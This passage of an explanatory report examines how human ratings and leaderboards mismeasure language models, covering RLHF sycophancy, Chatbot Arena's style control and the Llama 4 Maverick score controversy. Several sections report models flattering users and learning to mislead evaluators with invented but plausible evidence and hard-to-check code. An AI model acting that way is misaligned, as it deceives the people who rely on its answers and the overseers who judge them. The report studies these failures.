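Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made the chosen answers less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief or repeat a wrong attribution of a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the language model became more likely to repeat such attributions and to adjust its feedback to the user's tastes.

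In a harder test, the team prompted a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the reward model's picks were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

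Sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so reinforcement learning cannot be its only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured it in 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but this behavior appeared in every version with further training. That training starts with supervised fine-tuning, so preference optimization may strengthen the behavior without being its source.

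### Training a model on imperfect approval

Sharma and colleagues showed that approval and truth can diverge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both before and after training, on two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading task, a model chooses between two answers to a question about a passage, which averages about 5,000 tokens, and argues for its choice. In APPS, a programming task, a program counts as correct only if it passes every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

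The team used two small models, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. They fine-tuned each on examples and then trained it with reinforcement learning. For reading they tried two reward models, a general one trained on votes from Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another.

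Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten computer science and electronics students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. The team had dismissed careless candidates after a trial round and paid more for correct verdicts. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which model had written them.

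| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares the evaluators on the same questions. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' verdicts on the trained model's answers were less accurate than random guesses.

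#### How approval can rise while correctness stays flat

An invented example with 100 answers before training and 100 after has roughly the same pattern.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30 → 30 | 20 → 20 | 50 → 50 |
| Wrong answers | 20 → 32 | 30 → 18 | 50 → 50 |
| All answers | 50 → 62 | 50 → 38 | 100 → 100 |

Approval rises by 12 points although the model gives exactly as many correct answers as before. The whole increase comes from wrong answers, of which the evaluators now approve 64% instead of 40%. In general,

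approval = c · h + (1 − c) · f

where c is the share of answers that are correct, h the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. A developer who sees only the approval rate cannot tell whether c, h or f has changed.

The evaluators' comments show how the wrong answers became more convincing. Before training, the reading model invented evidence that was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and it sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other. After training, it still invented quotations and statistics, but they were plausible, and it defended its choice consistently.

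The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made it harder to read. Evaluators therefore relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the official tests, while a program from the model's earlier version passed 58% but failed the first test an evaluator tried. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540), so less effort does not explain the result.

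Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. A developer comparing the two kinds of model by approval would have chosen the less correct one.

### Time limits, old models and a failed replication

The reading evaluators had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour. Even before the reinforcement learning, they misjudged more than 40% of the answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. More time would probably have reduced the effect. But many real ratings are just as hasty, and Wen and colleagues point out that public votes by anonymous users may take only a minute. Approval also rose most on the programming task, where evaluators had more time and could test their verdicts.

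*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found a more serious problem in the training code. For the reading task, the code cut the stories given to the chat model so short that, in GPT-4o's judgment, 86% to 88% of the excerpts did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all, so it had no way to tell right answers from wrong ones. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the chat model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

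They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text therefore accounts for most of the lost improvement, and the slight decline may have depended on the older model or its prompt.

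Wen and colleagues said the limited information was meant to imitate human evaluators who cannot read everything. This is a reasonable experiment, but their 2024 paper does not mention the missing text and describes its training as a standard procedure. Its results are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead people.

The replication covered one of the three settings and had no human evaluators. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they did not repeat the training with these flaws fixed. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

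These faults do not affect the measurements of the evaluators, who did approve more of the wrong answers, whatever had made those answers convincing. A developer with the same bugs and no answer key would have seen approval rise by six to fourteen points and mistaken a broken training run for a success.

### Which human ratings can support a capability claim

Ratings can directly support a claim about what people like, for example that they find a model's explanations clearer or its tone more pleasant. To support a claim that a model is more often right, the raters must be able to recognize a right answer, and a developer has to test this on questions with known answers. Rearranging the formula for approval then gives an estimate of correctness:

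c = (approval − f) / (h − f)

Developers have to repeat the test for every new model. In the invented example, h stays at 0.60 while f rises from 0.40 to 0.64. A developer who measured f only before training would estimate the new model's correctness at (0.62 − 0.40)/(0.60 − 0.40), an impossible 110%. With the new f, the formula gives the true 50%. But h and f are now so close that a small error in either would change the estimate greatly, so these evaluators' ratings would be practically useless even after correction.

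Better raters and better conditions increase the difference between h and f. The experts in Wu and Aji's comparisons separated correct answers from badly wrong ones much more clearly than the crowdworkers did, and Hosking and colleagues found errors that paid raters with access to Google had missed. Specialists can therefore provide real evidence of accuracy if they have enough time and the source documents, and do not know which model wrote an answer. For programs, thorough tests provide even better evidence.

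Checking matters most for features that make an answer look reliable. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that readers can tell invented references from real ones only by looking them up, which raters usually don't do when giving preferences. People who vote in public comparisons or use a product during a test mostly don't check either, so these results alone support claims about popularity, not accuracy.

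Some judgments, such as whether a reply is harmful, can't be checked against a reference answer, but a developer can at least check whether raters are consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, which reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If an improvement in harmlessness depends on which raters are included, it is weak evidence that the model is safer.

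## Chatbot Arena tries to separate style from model strength, 2024 to 2025

Arena collects human ratings on a much larger scale than these experiments, from anonymous visitors who ask their own questions. By 2024, its ranking had become the usual way to compare chat models. In August 2024, Arena's team estimated how much length and formatting affected the votes and published a ranking that corrected for both.

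### From votes to scores

LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, opened Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a visitor chats with two anonymous models side by side and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, and only votes cast before the reveal count toward the ranking.

LMSYS first used the Elo system from chess, which updates both players' ratings after every game. In December 2023, when it had more than 130,000 votes, it switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives more stable ratings because it fits all the votes at once. This suits language models better, since a fixed version of a model does not improve or decline as a chess player does.

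The formula is the one used to train reward models, except that each model has a single strength β instead of a separate score for every answer:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B)

A logistic regression finds the strengths that make the actual votes as probable as possible. Multiplying them by 400/log(10), or about 174, puts them on the Elo scale. A model that beats another 60% of the time leads it by about 70 points. As with a reward model's scores, the zero point is arbitrary, so the team always gives one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1114, as described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. (LMArena is the company that the project became in 2025. It now calls itself Arena.)

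The ranking had advantages over older tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) acknowledges that it can in principle keep up as models improve, because visitors keep asking new questions. It also covers requests without a correct answer, such as writing an email or a story. By mid-2024, the site had 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, listed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies that had adopted the platform.

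In November 2024, the Latent Space podcast's *In the Arena* introduced Chatbot Arena as the de facto standard, with scores that many people cited more often than MMLU's. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were now using these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

Chiang and colleagues said the site measures "human satisfaction". The project's leaders limited this to the site's voters, telling Latent Space, "We represent the people that come and vote." They estimated that 20% to 30% of visitors were developers with coding questions. But a company that announced a high rank usually wanted readers to conclude something different, that its model was more capable.

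### A small model in sixth place

In August 2024, OpenAI's small and cheap GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Claude 3 Opus was 16th. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, by Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, opened with users' questions about why GPT-4o-mini was so good and why Claude ranked so low when people's experience suggested otherwise.

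The team suspected style. One model may write correct but terse answers, and another may write weaker ones that are long, detailed and attractively formatted. The ordinary score combines both qualities in one number. To separate them, the team added four terms to the regression:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z values describe how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. Each γ measures how much voters respond to one of these differences. The regression estimates the γ values and the model strengths together. The corrected ranking uses only the strengths, so it estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. The team called this method *style control*.

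#### A worked example

For length, the difference is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

If A's answer has 600 tokens and B's has 300, z is 300/900, or 0.33. Dividing by the combined length makes z reflect the relative difference, so a gap of 20 tokens gives a z of only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20.

Suppose the length coefficient is 0.6 (an invented value) and A and B are equally strong. The length term adds 0.6 · 0.33 = 0.2, and logistic(0.2) is 0.55. A therefore wins 55% of these votes, the same share a 35-point Elo lead would give it.

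As in the AlpacaEval example, the regression can separate this effect from a real difference in strength only if the lengths differ more in some battles than in others.

In the actual calculation, LMSYS normalizes each ratio again before the regression to put the four coefficients on a common scale. The published coefficients therefore do not apply directly to a ratio such as 0.33.

Arena estimates one length effect for all models, whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval, which inspired its method, estimates a separate effect for each. Using a single effect makes the estimate more precise, but the correction will be too strong or too weak for a model whose extra words are more or less useful than average.

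### What the correction changed

LMSYS ran the regression with all four style terms, with the three formatting terms alone, and with length alone.

| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had the largest effect, about eight times that of lists. If the extra normalization divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 Elo points, enough to win 56% of votes between equally strong models. A one-standard-deviation difference in lists adds about five points.

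The coefficient for lists is more than three times as high without the length term. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so leaving out length makes lists appear to explain votes that length explains better.

The next table shows how the overall ranks changed. Several models could share a rank because Arena treated models as tied when their confidence intervals overlapped.

| Model | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
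|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 5 | 6 → 4 | 6 → 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 6 → 4 | 6 → 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 8 | 6 → 11 | 6 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 15 | 6 → 15 | 6 → 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 14 | 16 → 8 | 16 → 10 |

The correction explained only part of the puzzle. GPT-4o-mini dropped five places and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, dropped twelve, while both Claude models rose. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to 11th. But ChatGPT-4o stayed first in every version, and GPT-4o-mini still ranked level with a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, although its overall rank did not change with all four terms included.

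Length had the largest effect on the average vote, but formatting had a larger effect on Claude 3 Opus's rank. Correcting for length alone moved the model up two places, while correcting for formatting alone moved it up eight. The size of a model's correction depends on the coefficient for each style feature and on how unusual the model's style is. Ranks exaggerate some of these changes, because a small change in score can move a model past several close competitors. Five of the models that LMSYS listed shared sixth place.

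### Emojis and an enthusiastic tone

By 2025, many new models wrote more emotionally than their predecessors. In April, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. With these additions, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

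Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them.

The 64% is a raw win rate, so it may partly reflect which models wrote the enthusiastic answers and how long those answers were. The regression accounts for both, and its coefficients for tone are small, at 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis is close to zero (−0.004), so there is no sign that voters liked the emojis themselves, though they may have liked the cheerful answers that contained them.

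Tone can also be hard to separate from quality. LMArena's example of a negative answer scolds the user for an unnecessary detail in a riddle, then gets the riddle wrong, saying Sally has seven sisters instead of one. Its neutral example fails to write the sentence the user requested. A voter who rejected either answer may have objected to the mistake rather than the tone.

### From voters' tastes to reward models

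A preference for formatting matters more when developers train models on it. For example, the general reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment learned from Arena votes. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined how such preferences pass from judges to reward models and then to chat models.

In 49,865 Arena votes, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of the preferred answers and 32% of the rejected ones, and bold text in 8% and 5%. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 picked the preferred answers, the gap for bold text was much larger, at 43% and 17%.

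Better models may format more, so these counts do not prove a bias. To test for one directly, the team removed a given feature from answers that had it, creating pairs that were otherwise identical. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 90% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with a list 76%, counting ties as half a win.

The team then tested how little biased data is enough to give a reward model such a preference. They took comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with GPT-4's ratings, and deleted every example that contained the feature. They then added a few pairs that differed only in this feature, with the formatted answer labeled as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer.

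| Biased pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 comparisons, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. A hundred pairs were enough to produce most of the preference for lists. The chat model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used even more after Zhang and colleagues trained it with DPO on examples they had chosen using biased reward models.

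In the added pairs, the formatted answer always won and nothing else differed, so the bias was unusually easy to learn. Arena votes favor lists only slightly and mix that preference with many others, so the experiment does not show how strong a bias a reward model would learn from them. It does show that developers cannot rule out a bias just because only a tiny part of the data contains it. Deleting those examples may not remove the bias either, since the reward model trained without any bold text still slightly preferred it. After other researchers corrected one public reward model for several biases, it preferred lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5%.

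### The same preferences on Scale AI's leaderboard

People outside Arena also favor long answers. In September 2025, the data company Scale AI launched a leaderboard that asks users of its own chat application to compare two answers in the middle of a conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes most of these users as casual. About 60% had made three or fewer comparisons, although 89% had at least a college education.

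Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their competitor won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are again raw rates, so some of the difference may come from stronger models writing more.

Scale AI also used a Bradley–Terry regression with style terms. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash often wrote long answers, and correcting for length alone moved Pro from first to fourth and Flash from fifth to tenth. Correcting for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because it often answered in plain text without headers or bold type. With all the corrections, GPT-5 Chat took first place.

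The regression included a third feature, the time an answer took to load. Users preferred slower answers, even after the correction for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but also that the regression may have left out another factor that explains the preference.

Slower answers may sometimes be better. Claude models with extended thinking take longer to answer, and they beat the versions without it on difficult prompts. When Scale AI corrected for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking fell from second to seventh. The correction may have partly removed an unfair advantage and partly penalized the model for work that improved its answers.

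### When longer answers are also better

The same problem affects Arena's correction for length. LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a reasoning question step by step, which makes the answer longer but can also make it more accurate. Statisticians call such a hidden common cause a *confounder*.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can bias the regression. Suppose half of the questions need reasoning. On these, model A writes out its reasoning in 600 tokens and is right 80% of the time, while model B gives only the answer in 300 tokens and is right 60% of the time. Voters pick the correct answer, split evenly when both are right or both are wrong, and ignore length. On the other half, the two models give answers of equal length and quality.

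| Questions | z for length | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.33 | 60% |
| Other | 0 | 50% |
| All | – | 55% |

The ordinary score gives A a deserved lead of 35 points. Style control shows A winning only when its answers are longer. It rates the two models as equally strong and attributes all of A's wins to length, with a coefficient of 1.2, although these voters do not care about length. The real leaderboard estimates the coefficient from all models' battles, so the correction would probably remove only part of A's lead.

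By contrast, Arena can safely correct for which side of the screen an answer appears on, because position doesn't affect accuracy, whereas added length may improve it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it found in May 2026 that voters in one kind of battle favored the answer on the left, and added a term to the regression to correct for this.

### Whether style should count

Even a perfect estimate of style's effect would not settle whether to remove it. LMSYS wrote that a strong effect makes sense because people care about how a model says something as well as what it says. The project's leaders told Latent Space that they tried not to judge whether voters' biases were good or bad. They offered style control to people who wanted to compare models at equal length, and kept the ordinary ranking for everyone else.

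Manning's *Style and information*, a chapter in a book on RLHF, defends style more strongly. It argues that style is part of the information, since telling a known story in a new way can produce a bestseller. It attributes the very high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 to a more fun personality and concludes that if RLHF makes models more fun, "that is delivered value".

There is a good argument against dismissing votes influenced by style. A reader may find a step faster in a numbered list than in a dense paragraph, and someone who chats for entertainment benefits from a funnier model. In these cases, the ranking uncorrected for style is the better guide. But a company that uses the uncorrected score to claim greater capability may be reporting a false gain, even if every voter was sincere.

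Style control also does not make votes measure correctness. If two answers have the same length and formatting, all four style terms are zero and the correction has no effect. If one of these answers is wrong and voters do not notice, their votes count in full. A confident tone, which misled the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, might win such a vote, and the four original terms do not include tone.

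Random votes, by contrast, make two models look closer in strength than they are without favoring either one. If 30% of voters click at random, a model that would otherwise win 70% of the time wins only 64%. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Such a filter can catch people who click arbitrarily, but not careful readers who lack the knowledge to spot a factual error. Finding those errors requires checking the answers themselves, which Arena began doing in 2026 with a separate factuality ranking.

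### A new default without a randomized test

In November 2024, style control was still optional. One of the project's leaders told Latent Space that the team was considering making it the default, but that doing so would introduce the team's opinion. The exact date of the change is unclear, but style control had evidently become the default on other leaderboards by August 26, 2025, when Arena returned its search ranking to the standard Bradley–Terry score because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. By 2026, Arena published its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

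The correction seems reasonably stable. LMArena found little change in the style coefficients between April and July 2025, and it released 140,000 conversations with the length and formatting data that others need to repeat the analysis. Differences in quality could still confound the coefficients, however, because longer answers may have been better throughout the period.

In August 2024, LMSYS announced plans for randomized trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. In April 2025, LMArena still described its analysis as observational. Arena's changelog for July 2025 to October 2026 lists many changes to the data and the scoring but no such trial.

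Formatting would be easier to test than length. The site could display a random half of the answers as plain text, with every word unchanged, and compare the votes. To test length, someone would have to shorten answers without removing anything useful, and people may disagree about what is useful.

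## Llama 4 Maverick's leaderboard score and how it was reported, April 2025

In April 2025, about seven months after LMSYS introduced style control, Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score that a different version of the model had earned. Arena then published some of the votes and ranked the downloadable version, so outsiders could compare the two.

### From second place to 32nd

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), compared Maverick with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on standard benchmarks. It also credited Maverick with a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena".

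That score was the second highest on Arena, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o. But according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers who read Meta's documentation found that the version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and was not the one Meta had released. TechCrunch had reported the discrepancy first.

Many testers had already noticed that Maverick behaved differently on Arena than on other services. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), the researcher Nathan Lambert explained the difference by pointing to the sentence about the experimental version. He called the Arena version's character "juvenile" and said the downloadable version was "quite smart" and had a reasonable tone.

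By April 8, Arena had published a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced. Arena released more than 2,000 battles for public review, promised to rank the downloadable version and announced a change to its policies. It said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

On April 12, the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd, according to an update to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). On April 7, the experimental version had ranked fifth, with 1307 points, in Arena's style-controlled ranking, which removes the estimated effect of length and formatting. The Decoder published screenshots of the Arena tables showing both ranks.

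### What the released battles showed

The battles included the users' requests, both answers and the votes. According to The Decoder, the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers than its opponents in these battles and often used emojis.

A reader of the thezvi newsletter gave a more detailed and much angrier description. Nearly every answer opened by praising the user, with lines like "That's a very insightful question!" Simple questions often got more than 1,000 words, full of emojis, numbered lists, bold text and jokes, and the actual answer might not appear until 500 words in. The reader speculated that this style hid mistakes, because a user who would notice a wrong sum in the first line might miss it in a long text.

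In *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, Beebom's reviewer also found it "baffling" that users kept preferring wordy and often incorrect answers. Neither reader reported counting the errors or comparing them with those in opposing models' answers, so their impressions are good evidence of the answers' style but weak evidence of their accuracy. Arena said that style and tone had been an important factor.

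LMArena used one example from that month to illustrate a "very positive" tone, without naming the model. A user asked which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The model called this "a very specific and delightful question", named James Dean and continued for more than 200 words, with emojis, anecdotes about the dog and a list of sources. LMArena did not say whether the answer was correct.

### What can explain the gap

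Style control lowered the experimental version by three places, but the downloadable version ranked 30 places below it. One possible reason is that style control missed most of what voters liked, since its four original terms do not cover praise, jokes or emojis. LMArena's later correction for emojis and tone also lowered the experimental version's rank. However, tone had a small effect, so it probably can't explain the whole gap unless voters responded to it much more strongly in this model than in others. The later correction's five tone labels also don't record whether an answer flatters the user or makes a good joke.

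The two versions may also have differed in the quality of their answers. Meta said it trained Maverick with supervised examples, then reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO to improve its responses, but it did not say what it had changed in the experimental version. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the chatty style came from a reward model, hand-picked examples or a hidden instruction, or whether the changes also improved the content.

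It is impossible to tell from the rankings alone which of these explanations is right. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the experimental version leads the downloadable one by 140 points in the ordinary ranking and by 60 points with style control. By the regression's estimate, length and formatting then account for 80 points of the lead. The other 60 could come from the tone, from better answers, or from both.

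Ranks also don't show how much a score has changed. Under style control, the experimental version fell only three places, but its score dropped 110 points, from 1417 to 1307. If both rankings fix Mixtral 8x7B at 1114, style control removed more than a third of the experimental version's lead over that older model. Its rank probably changed little because other leading models also wrote long, formatted answers and lost points. The Decoder does not specify whether the downloadable version's 32nd place came from the ordinary ranking or the style-controlled one. If it came from the ordinary ranking, style control might have moved that version up and narrowed the gap between the two.

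Tests with known answers suggest that the downloadable version's lower rank was about right. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models that the research group was tracking when it was released. That rank and its 32nd place among more than 200 models on Arena both put it in roughly the top seventh. On Artificial Analysis's index of seven tests, Maverick scored 49, later corrected to 50, level with GPT-4o and behind DeepSeek V3 at 53. It did badly on Fiction.live's test of long stories, answering 28.1% of the questions correctly with 120,000 tokens of text, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6%.

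On these tests, the released model was capable but not close to the best. Finding out whether the experimental version was any better would require running the same tests on it, but Meta had not released it. "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on," the developer Simon Willison told The Verge.

The score of 1417 was a false gain for the downloadable Maverick because a different model, the experimental version, earned it. It is unclear whether the score was also misleading about the experimental version's capability. Judging by the battles, voters probably chose many of its responses for their style, but nobody has measured how many.

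### Meta's reply and the rumor about test sets

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that the experimental version was chat-optimized and "also performs well on LMArena". Gabriel did not explain in the statement why Meta had used the experimental version's score to advertise the downloadable version.

A separate accusation spread at the same time from a forum popular with Chinese speakers in North America, where an anonymous user who claimed to have worked at Meta wrote that its managers had mixed benchmark test questions into Llama 4's training data. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, replied that this was "simply not true" and that "we would never do that". He said people saw uneven quality because outside services needed several days to get their implementations of the models working properly.

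There is no good evidence for the accusation in the forum post, which offered only the word of an anonymous author. Al-Dahle's denial doesn't bear on the Arena score, because Arena's visitors write their own questions and there is no fixed answer key to train on. Faulty implementations could explain some of the poor early results on other services, and they might have lowered the downloadable version's rank if Arena's copy had the same faults. But they cannot explain why Meta reported the score of a customized model.

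### How the press handled the score

The headline of Beebom's launch report, *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models*, said that the new models beat GPT-4o and Grok 3 on Arena. The article credited the score of 1417 to Maverick itself and called it impressive for a model with only 17 billion active parameters. It did not mention an experimental version or explain that the score came from users' votes. A reader would naturally have concluded that the downloadable model was the second most capable in the world.

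By contrast, iClarified's *Meta Launches New Llama 4 Herd AI Models* kept Meta's qualification and attributed the score to "an experimental chat version of Maverick". This was accurate but probably warned few readers. Willison quoted the same words from Meta at launch in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, but later told The Verge that he was "kicking myself for not reading the small print". The phrase does not make clear that the tested model was not the one Meta released.

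After the disclosure, reports generally named the right model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* was also the most direct about what Arena measures. It explained that people pick the answers they like better, and said the result was not particularly meaningful as a benchmark. The table compares five reports.

| Report | Model credited with the score | Explanation of the score | Later changes to the article |
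|---|---|---|---|
| Beebom, at launch | Maverick, without qualification | None | No correction as of January 2026 |
| The Decoder, April 7 | Experimental version | Possible tuning for human voters, with the style-controlled rank | Dated updates on April 9 and 12, including the 32nd place |
| The Verge, April 7 | Experimental version | People compare two answers and vote | Dated update with Meta's statement |
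| heise online, after disclosure | Experimental version | People choose the answer they like better | None |
| Beebom, after disclosure | Experimental version | Partial, through a description of the released votes | None |

Beebom's second article described the 1417 points as Meta's claim but did not mention that Beebom's launch report had presented the score as the released model's own. Anyone who found only the launch report would still have the wrong information. The Decoder handled this best, because a reader who opened its original article a week later would find the new evidence at the top, with dates.

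Later headlines in heise online and Gizmodo (*Meta Cheated on AI Benchmarks*) accused Meta of cheating, although heise online and The Verge both noted that Arena had no explicit rule against testing a customized model. Meta's announcement had also mentioned the experimental version, but in words that even a specialist overlooked, so "misleading" would have been easier to defend than "cheating."

When Meta launched its next major model in April 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that the company had "later admitted" to using specialized, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores in particular areas. In his April 2025 statement, Gabriel had acknowledged only one chat version on one leaderboard. *The Llama 4 Herd*, a January 2026 survey of the models' technical documentation, classes the 1417 points as a marketing claim, separate from the benchmark results in Meta's documentation.

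Anyone reporting the launch could have avoided most of these problems with one sentence, stating that Arena voters preferred an unreleased, chat-tuned version of Maverick to most other models. This wording specifies who judged, what they judged and which model they saw, without making a claim about accuracy or reasoning.

### Testing 27 versions in private

Later in April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* described another way to get a high score on Arena. Companies could test unreleased models there under anonymous names and did not have to publish the results. The researchers collected battles from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private models from Meta, all tested shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had 43 including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will look better than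 one that tests a single version, even if its models are no better on average.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on Arena and had complained about how rarely its models appeared there. They acknowledged this in the paper. They also had no access to the private models' scores, so they estimated the advantage in two other ways.

In a simulation with an average score of 1200, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points higher than a single version. A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

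#### Arena's answer

Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and was unrelated to its actual votes. It calculated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped.

Arena rejected the charge of favoritism too. It said any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that companies may test several versions, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear. In a response that 404 Media quoted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before its release,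 as it had helped many other companies.

A short calculation shows where a figure like 11 points comes from. If two models are evenly matched, the standard error of a score after n votes is about

174 · 2/√n

or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The best of N identical models then exceeds the true score by this error multiplied by the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.87 for 20, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Fifty identical models with 3,000 votes each therefore give an advantage of about 14 points. Ties make the votes less noisy and would lower this figure, so Arena's 11 points are plausible.

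The experiment with identical copies fits the same calculation. The copies' confidence intervals of about ±21 points correspond to a standard error of nearly 11, so two copies will differ by about 12 points on average, and a difference of 17 is not unusual. The result confirms that a company could gain a few places by luck, but it doesn't contradict Arena's estimate for models with more votes.

#### Luck and real preference

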